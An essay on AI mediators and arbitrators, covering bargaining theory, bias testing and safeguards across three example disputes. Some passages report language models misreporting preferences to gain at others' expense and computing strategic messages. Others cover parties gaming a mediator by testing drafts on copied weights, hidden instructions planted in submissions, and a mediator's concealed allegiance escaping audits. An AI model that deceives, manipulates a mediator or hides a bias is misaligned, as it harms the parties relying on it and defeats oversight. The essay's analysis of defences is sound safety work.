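The theoretical case is strongest for repeated dealings. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) gives each party a quota of claims. Suppose a supplier and a customer have 50 similar disputes, and the supplier's limit is equally likely to be at any of five levels. The mediator lets the supplier claim the highest level in exactly ten disputes. If the supplier exaggerates in a dispute it cares little about, it has one fewer strong claim for a dispute it cares a lot about. As the number of disputes grows, the loss from private information becomes negligible. *Comment on Jackson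 and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a technical bound in the paper, but the theorem still holds.

The method requires many independent disputes and a known distribution of limits. It could suit two companies that disagree about deliveries every week, but not Egypt and Ethiopia, whose dispute is over a single dam. Repeated disputes can also make parties more secretive, since a party that reveals its limit in one dispute may face a tougher opponent in the next.

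Adding issues to a single negotiation helps only in some cases. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) analyses two parties trading two assets for money. If each party owns one asset and the two are worth more together than separately, the parties can sometimes make every worthwhile trade, because each will pay a lot to complete the pair. If one party owns both, this is impossible. The results reverse when the assets are substitutes, worth less together than separately. A mediator therefore can't assume that adding issues will make it possible to pay the parties enough to be honest.

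Whether trade can be fully efficient also depends on the parties' attitudes to risk. Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that the parties care only about their average gain. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that fully efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are sufficiently averse to risk and certain other conditions hold.

Evidence from real bargaining suggests that the theorem's limit may be a minor problem in some markets. Larsen (2020, *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*) studied about 265,000 negotiations over used cars sold to dealers. The best possible procedure would have lost only $9 to $59 per car because of private information. Actual bargaining lost far more, 12% to 23% of the available gain, and 17% to 24% of negotiations failed even though the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. An auction before each negotiation gave both sides a starting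 price, but parties to an unusual dispute may know much less about each other.

Better mediation can recover part of this loss. In *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, Larsen, Lu and Zhang found that high-performing mediators in the same trade were 22% more likely to close a deal than low performers, because they helped the parties agree faster, not because they pressed them to continue.

Limited rationality is a less reliable protection. People may be honest because they can't calculate a better lie, but they may also lie when honesty would serve them just as well. Many weak players in the experiment by Casella and colleagues lied, even though the computer's rule was designed to make honesty worthwhile. A party that can't calculate the best lie can also now ask a language model to calculate it.

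### When one party has better help

Language models can already support strategic reporting, though unevenly. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight models as advisers whose interests differed from the listener's. Without strategic guidance, the models exaggerated so predictably that a listener who knew the pattern could correct for it. When told how many categories the theoretically best vague strategy would use, the strongest reasoning model worked out the exact categories in 84% to 99% of its messages, while models without reasoning never did. Using the strategy usually hurt the adviser in that experiment, so the results do not show what the models would do when vagueness helps the adviser.

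*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested language models that submitted rankings to systems that match participants with partners. Under one manipulable rule, some models with access to everyone's preferences misreported their own and gained at others' expense. Under another rule, misreporting often backfired. A party with a stronger model may therefore find advantageous lies that its opponent's model misses.

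A party with better help can also gain an advantage without lying. Suppose different truthful wordings of the seller's submission shift the proposed price with a standard deviation of $2. A single draft would shift it by zero on average, but if she tries 100 drafts on a copy of the mediator and submits the best, she can expect to gain about $5. In a sale with a $20 gain to divide, that would raise her share from $10 to $15. She would have to guess the buyer's submission when testing her drafts, so her real advantage would probably be smaller.

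A party that has its own copy of the weights can re-run the mediator's work to check it, but can also test drafts of its submission on the copy to see which get a better result. The parties could agree to withhold the copies until both have filed their submissions, although this does not work for an open-weight model that anyone can download. If the copies are not withheld, both parties should have the same access to the model and enough computing time to use it.

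Some influence is fair. A lawyer who finds a relevant invoice, for example, should change the result. To isolate the effect of wording, testers can take disputes with equal merits and have a skilled writer improve one side's submission without adding facts. They then repeat the test for the other side. The written specification could limit how far better wording may shift the result, such as 2 points out of 100. If the mediator exceeds that limit, the operator could offer both parties the same drafting assistant or have a separate model rewrite every submission in the same plain style.

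### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it helps against | Cost in privacy | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured submissions | Hidden instructions and persuasive wording | Exact limits and priorities end up in one record | Filling in the form and checking it |
| Clarifying questions | Gaps in a less skilled party's case, and some false claims | A question can reveal what the other party said | At least one more round |
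| Showing each party how the mediator understood it | Misreadings and distorted summaries | Little, if each party sees only its own position | One round of review and correction |

A structured submission replaces free text with fixed fields, such as the amount claimed, the evidence for it and the party's priorities. It gives the most protection when a separate copy of the model handles each party's submission. If the copy that reads A's text sees nothing else and can fill in only A's fields, a hidden instruction from A cannot alter B's case. The instruction could still make A's own case look stronger, so a program should check that each entry has the right form, and people should check it against the evidence. Gudiño-Rosero warns that structured summaries can lose nuance, introduce a slant or contain errors, and that some attacks may survive the conversion. In a family dispute, the lost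 nuance may be what matters most to one party.

The form should also collect only the information the mediator needs. If the mediator uses a fixed price, for example, neither party has to disclose a limit.

Clarifying questions help a party without a lawyer most, because the mediator can ask for a date or document that a lawyer would have included. They can also expose a lie that conflicts with other evidence, but not a lie about the least a party would accept. However, they can reveal one party's allegations to the other. If the mediator asks a landlord whether the heating failed in March, the landlord learns what the tenant has alleged. The mediator can avoid this by writing its first questions to each party before it reads the other's submission. Those questions will miss contradictions between the two accounts, and the mediator needs the parties' consent to raise those contradictions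 later.

The mediator can easily show each party how it understood that party's view, and the party can check this without technical knowledge. The party can then add any missing point before the omission affects a proposal. Gudiño-Rosero suggests going further by letting participants choose among summaries of everyone's opinions, which would help filter out manipulation. That suits a citizens' assembly, but in caucus mediation it would disclose what each side had said in private.

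Corrections also give a skilled party another chance to improve its case, so both parties need the same number of rounds and the same deadline, which should fall before either learns anything about the other's report. Under Myerson's rule, a seller with a limit of $0 who learned that the buyer had reported $100 would expect to gain about $67 by claiming a limit of $80, compared with $50 by telling the truth.

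## Choosing the checks for three disputes of rising stakes

Testing, auditing and guarding an AI mediator can cost far more than a small dispute is worth, so parties have to choose the checks that address their own fears. The three cases are a builder's unpaid bill, a stream that two communities share, and the Nile. The first two disputes are invented, but the services and proposals are real. The costs, values and probabilities in all three cases are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

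### A builder's unpaid bill

A roofing contractor claims $60,000 from a hotel owner, who says the new roof leaks. If they went to court, the contractor would expect to keep about $36,000 after legal costs, and the owner would expect to spend about $48,000 in all. Any settlement between those figures would leave both better off.

They could start with a mediation bot. Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri* describes one from the company Dyspute.ai. Adri interviews each party privately about events, documents and what a resolution would look like, then immediately makes a non-binding proposal. The parties vote on it, comment in private and can make counteroffers. The first version ran without a human mediator, but many testers said they would feel more comfortable with a human involved. The company now sells Adri to mediation providers, whose staff can see everything and step in.

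The alternative is an AI arbitrator. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), an AI system drafts an award, which a human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite before signing. Each claim or counterclaim costs $2,500. The service handles commercial and construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator*. The award is binding unless the parties agree at the start to make it advisory.

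The contractor's main fear is that the AI has learned to favour owners. The owner fears that the contractor, who has such disputes every year, knows better how to write for it. Lawyers raised similar concerns when the American Arbitration Association launched its AI arbitrator (Er, Smiley and colleagues, 2025, *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*). One wondered whether a system trained on more than 1,500 past awards might favour owners in home improvement disputes. Two others expected parties to rehearse their arguments on "shadow" models that imitate the arbitrator. The association now sells a similar tool, the Resolution Simulator, which gives a single party a non-binding simulated decision to help it plan (American Arbitration Association, *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*).

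The parties should require that equally strong evidence gets the same result whether it supports the contractor or the owner, and that the AI summarises both sides' documents equally accurately. Equal gain would be a poor definition of impartiality here, because the roof either leaks or it doesn't.

Neither operator has disclosed much that would show whether its system meets this definition. Dyspute.ai instructs Adri to work only from the case file and disregard demographic information, and it scores every proposal against its own quality criteria. These precautions don't show how Adri behaves in practice, and pilot programmes were only beginning to produce data from real cases when the magazine interviewed the founder, Renee Jackson. A swap test would show whether the instruction about demographics works.

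The American Arbitration Association describes more procedures. Parties can correct the AI's summaries, a committee oversees the system, and the association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* mentions continuous performance scoring. Two of the lawyers in Er and colleagues' study credited the association with being open about its model, data and testing. But its product page gives no figures on how often the drafts favour contractors or owners, and parties never see the AI's draft award or its analysis of the key issues. Oversight procedures alone are weak evidence of impartiality. In a survey the association sponsored, 87% of respondents said their organisations had some form of AI governance, but only 22% said it was operating effectively (the association's *Most Organizations Have AI Governance; Few Say It Works in Practice*).

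According to Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, the association also reports that human arbitrators disagree with the AI about as often as they disagree with each other. That is reassuring about competence but is little evidence about bias. Suppose two human arbitrators would disagree in 20 of 100 cases, each favouring the owner in ten. An AI that disagreed with a human in 20 cases and favoured the owner in all 20 would have the same disagreement rate.

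Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports an experiment that found a similar pattern. Two models judged 99 customer complaints against a cryptocurrency exchange, using the same instructions as human jurors. Customers won three cases with ChatGPT 5.5 and 14 with Claude Opus 4.7. The next version, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with Opus 4.7 on 88 cases, but in ten of the other 11 the decision switched from the customer to the company. If switches were equally likely in either direction, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

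The newer version had required more proof from whoever brought the claim. That may be better law, so the change isn't necessarily bias. Still, a company that knew about it would have a reason to name that version in its contracts. The authors recommend panels of several models, which would help only if the models' leanings differ. All three authors hold positions at Kleros, a company that resolves disputes with panels of jurors, so they have an interest in that conclusion.

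Surveys of trust cannot fill the gap. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) describes a study, sponsored by the association and the legal research company Jus Mundi, which found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who do not. Experience may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted AI may have chosen to use it. *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (Simson, 2026) reported in March that many lawyers were reluctant to be the first to try the AI Arbitrator.

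A proper test would cost too much for one $60,000 dispute, but a builders' association and a property owners' association could split the cost. Writing 100 pairs of mirrored disputes, at two hours a pair and $150 an hour, would cost $30,000, or $30 a case over 1,000 cases. The associations would have to rerun the test whenever the model changed. The contractor and the owner would then need only a few hours to check the AI's summaries. They could also ask which model version will handle their case, how often human arbitrators change the AI's drafts, and in whose favour. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know whether human review confirmed or overturned the AI's decision.

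The contractor has to decide before the case begins whether to refuse the AI-led process. Once both parties have agreed to it, the case can move to another process only if both agree or the association decides the case is unsuitable. A party can challenge the human arbitrator for bias, but the rules provide no equivalent challenge to the AI. If the operator won't name the model version, or the shared test shows that the AI clearly favors owners, the contractor should insist on the advisory option or a human arbitrator. Even after a good test result, the contractor would not know whether the human arbitrator had corrected a slanted AI draft or signed it unchanged.

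### Two communities and one stream

Suppose 600 farmers live along a stream, and 250 herders bring their cattle to it in the dry season. The farmers want to divert more water for irrigation, and the herders want guaranteed access downstream.

The herders have few written records and speak a dialect that seldom appears online, so they expect an AI mediator to understand the farmers better. The farmers suspect that the charity paying for the mediator sympathises with the herders. People on both sides worry that something they say in private will reach their neighbours.

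Because the farmers could outvote the herders, the communities would probably choose a definition of impartiality that gives each side equal weight and requires the mediator to represent both equally accurately. They could agree, for example, that a plan goes forward only if at least 60% of each side approves it.

The research organisation Forethought proposes such a process, called "fast facilitation", in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. An AI system holds short private interviews with between three and 300 people, maps what they agree and disagree about, and checks a summary with key participants. It then proposes next steps, which people approve or complain about until the plan has broad support. Forethought considers this fairly feasible with current technology. It sees prompt injection and blatant lying as problems to solve, and suggests that enough transparency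 might let participants find such abuse themselves.

With 850 people, the organisers would have to interview a sample, such as 150 from each side. They should draw names at random, because a list chosen by the elders might leave out women or hired herders.

People would do most of the checks by reading and listening. A committee from each community would help write the mediator's instructions, which should fit on a page so that someone can read them aloud in both languages. Each committee would keep a paper copy. A herder needs no technical training to object to an instruction such as "Treat existing fields as fixed", which favours the farmers.

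An open log would list the reasons for each proposed clause and how many people on each side had raised each one. It could not include the interviews, because in a small community a complaint about one broken fence can identify the person who made it. For the same reason, each speaker should approve the wording that goes into the log.

Ratings could show where the mediator had misunderstood someone. Suppose 50 people from each community hear its account of their own side's position, and 44 farmers but only 35 herders call it accurate. If people in both groups were equally likely to call their account accurate, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 3% of the time. The herders may just be harder to please, so the organisers should ask them which points are wrong and, with the speakers' permission, check those points against the recordings.

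Cryptography would add little for these communities. Attestation could confirm that the approved software was running, but few villagers could check the report themselves, so most would have to trust an expert. Attestation also would not prevent mistranslation or slanted instructions, which are the more likely problems. If the dispute involved armed groups or a government with something to gain, stronger protection for the interviews would be worthwhile.

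The whole process might cost about $10,000. The 300 half-hour interviews would take 150 hours, which comes to $4,500 for an interviewer and an interpreter paid $15 an hour each. Most of the rest would go to travel, use of the model, and two joint workshops at $2,000 each.

Either community should walk out if a private remark becomes public, if someone changes the instructions without involving its committee, or if the mediator keeps repeating a position that the community has corrected. Neither community could be sure that people spoke freely. A herder who depends on an elder for grazing rights may approve whatever the elder approves, and neither a log nor a vote would reveal this.

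### Two rival states

Egypt and Ethiopia have more to fear from each other and far more money to spend on checks. Egypt might worry that a mediator would treat the dam's current operation as settled, while Ethiopia might worry that it would do the same with Egypt's current water use. Both would suspect the vendor and its government, and neither could risk a leak of the lowest terms it would accept.

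The two countries would struggle to adopt equal gain over the fallback as a standard, because they disagree about what would happen in a drought without an agreement. They could more easily agree on three narrower requirements. First, if the countries' positions are swapped in invented river disputes, the results should swap too. Second, the mediator should represent both submissions with equal accuracy. Third, it should offer several options on each major issue and trace each one to its sources, so that no single text is treated as "the fair solution".

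To check this, they would need audits by opposed teams and a machine in joint custody. Two teams of 20 specialists, at $200,000 a person, would cost $8 million for a year. A guarded room and equipment would probably bring the total above $10 million. Either state should leave if someone changes the model without its signature, if its own secrets leak, or if its auditors find favouritism that the other team can reproduce. All of these checks could still miss a hidden allegiance that appears only under narrow conditions.

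Forethought also sketches a system for complex negotiations. Each party has an AI delegate that learns its preferences and bargains for it. The delegates talk through a neutral mediator, which receives private information from both without passing it on and searches for deals that both parties would welcome. A trusted third party runs the mediator, or, when the stakes are higher, cryptography and transparent code replace the third party. Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, and aims to make such occasions rare or hard to recognise. It thinks experiments are possible now, but that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations is not yet achievable. It also says that getting a delegate to serve its party's real interests, rather than flatter the party, for example, is an unsolved problem.

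Its sketch of AI arbitration goes further by having the parties' contract send any dispute to an AI adjudicator, which would gather evidence, consider how the law applies and how each party would see the matter, and explain its decision. Money held in escrow could then move automatically. A party could pay a small fee for a deeper automated review, pay more for human auditors, or go to court as a last resort. Forethought thinks the full version would need fairness and neutrality at a level "which isn't attainable today". It recommends starting with low stakes and running AI arbitration alongside ordinary arbitration, so that people can compare the results before anyone relies on the AI's decisions.

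For states, even a neutral decision is not enough, because no court can make them obey it. Some people therefore argue that rivals could build an AI that enforces their settlement. They note that war is costly, so some agreement would nearly always suit both sides better. States fight anyway, partly because neither side can trust the other to keep its promises once the balance of power has changed. Within a country, people can rely on contracts because the government punishes those who break them. An AI that controlled weapons might do the same between countries, following agreed rules indefinitely. The rivals could train it together, inspect each other's models and hold its weights in joint custody.

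There are serious objections. Examining a model's weights does not reveal everything it will do, a partner could sabotage the joint training, and the tools for detecting sabotage need checking too. Rapid progress in AI could also make agreement harder. A state close to a decisive lead may prefer to wait and dictate terms, while its rival may prefer to attack before its opponent gains that lead. Even a successful settlement might harm everyone else, because it would serve whoever held power at the time and could make that power permanent.

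The reply to the first objection is that rivals do not need perfect verification, only enough to make the agreement better than the alternative. States have signed arms treaties without being able to read each other's minds. A simple formula shows how much verification is enough. Let *H* be the value to a party of accepting an honest system, *B* the value of accepting a biased one, and *F* the value of its fallback. If *q* is the chance that the system is biased, the party should accept when (1 − *q*)*H* + *qB* is greater than *F*, or

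*q* < (*H* − *F*) / (*H* − *B*)

Suppose Ethiopia values an honestly enforced settlement at 100, one enforced by a mediator secretly loyal to Egypt at 0, and the present stalemate at 90. It should accept the settlement only if the chance of a hidden allegiance is below 10%. In the earlier example, a clean audit reduced Ethiopia's suspicion to between 3% and 13%. That range includes 10%, so Ethiopia still could not tell whether to accept. If the alternative were a war that Ethiopia valued at 50, it could accept a chance of up to 50%, and the same audit would be more than enough.

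The reply is therefore sound, but it means that desperate parties should accept poorly verified systems. It also gives a strong state a reason to threaten its rival, because the worse the rival's alternative, the lower the standard of proof it can insist on.

Limiting the enforcer's power would be safer. It could control a deposit from each country instead of weapons. If one country broke the agreement, for example by not making the agreed water releases, the other would receive its deposit. If a disloyal enforcer could reduce Ethiopia's outcome only to 80, Ethiopia could tolerate a 50% chance of disloyalty even with the stalemate worth 90. But the deposit would deter only violations that gain the violator less than the deposit, so the enforcer would support a more limited agreement.

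### Why binding decisions need more proof

The same formula shows why a party needs less proof for a proposal it can refuse. Suppose an honest AI arbitrator would leave the roofing contractor with $42,000 on average after fees, and a biased one with $24,000. Since the contractor expects $36,000 from court, it should accept a binding award only if it thinks the chance of bias is below 6/18, or 33%. If the award is advisory, the contractor can reject a biased award and go to court, losing only the $2,500 fee. This raises *B* from $24,000 to $33,500 and the tolerable chance of bias from 33% to 71%.

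A party that discovers bias after a binding award has few remedies. The association's rules allow the human arbitrator to correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors at that point. Courts offer limited help because awards are generally final and immune from review on their merits (Schafler, Howie and colleagues, 2026, *Superior Court of Québec*).

In April 2026 the Superior Court of Quebec annulled an arbitration award in which an AI tool had invented every legal citation. It was the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The court annulled the award because the arbitrator had delegated part of his decision to AI. It held that a legal error by the arbitrator was not a ground for annulment, as Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*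 reports. Invented citations are easy to prove, but a party that lost because of a slight bias in a well-sourced draft would have much less evidence to show a court.

However, the right to refuse a proposal does not protect secrets. If a mediator tells the hotel owner that the contractor would accept $36,000, the contractor cannot undo the disclosure by rejecting the proposal. Parties therefore need at least as much proof of confidentiality from a mediator as from an arbitrator, because they tell a mediator things they would never tell an arbitrator.

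### When a first proposal anchors the talks

A rejected proposal can still affect the outcome because people's judgements tend to stay close to the first number they hear, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Adri makes the first proposal so that the parties don't argue over who should start and with what figure. This probably saves time, but it gives the bot's opening figure unusual influence.

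Suppose the contractor and the owner would otherwise have settled at $42,000, and Adri first proposes $38,000. If the contractor accepts, it loses $4,000. If it refuses, but Adri's figure still shifts the eventual settlement halfway, to $40,000, it loses $2,000. A biased binding award would have cost it $18,000, so the rule still holds in this case. But a $2,000 loss is too small for one contractor to investigate, even though such losses would total $2 million over 1,000 similar disputes. This is another reason for trade associations to pay for tests together, even when every proposal is non-binding.

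Adri also shows each party how the other voted. If the contractor accepts $42,000 and the owner refuses, the owner learns that the contractor would settle for that amount and can push for less. Each party therefore has a reason to reject the first proposal even if it likes the terms. A provider could prevent this by announcing only whether both parties had accepted, as mediators usually do with such proposals.

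Anchoring is a greater concern when it affects the person who decides. In the association's process, the human arbitrator sees the AI's analysis and draft before signing the award. The arbitrator is free to reject the draft, but it may still influence the award, which binds the parties. Arbitrators could write down a provisional outcome before they open the draft, and the association could publish how often and in which direction the two differ. That would take time, and two of the lawyers in Er and colleagues point out that an arbitrator who reviews all the evidence independently may lose much of the efficiency the AI was supposed to provide.

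The right to refuse protects parties least when refusing would be disastrous. The contractor can lose at most $6,000 by accepting a biased settlement instead of an even one, because below $36,000 it would rather go to court. If failed talks could lead to war, a state might accept terms far worse than an even settlement, so a biased opening proposal could harm it much more. Egypt and Ethiopia should therefore not let an AI mediator make the first proposal, however thoroughly they have audited it. Each could submit its own draft under seal, and the mediator would open both together before proposing anything.
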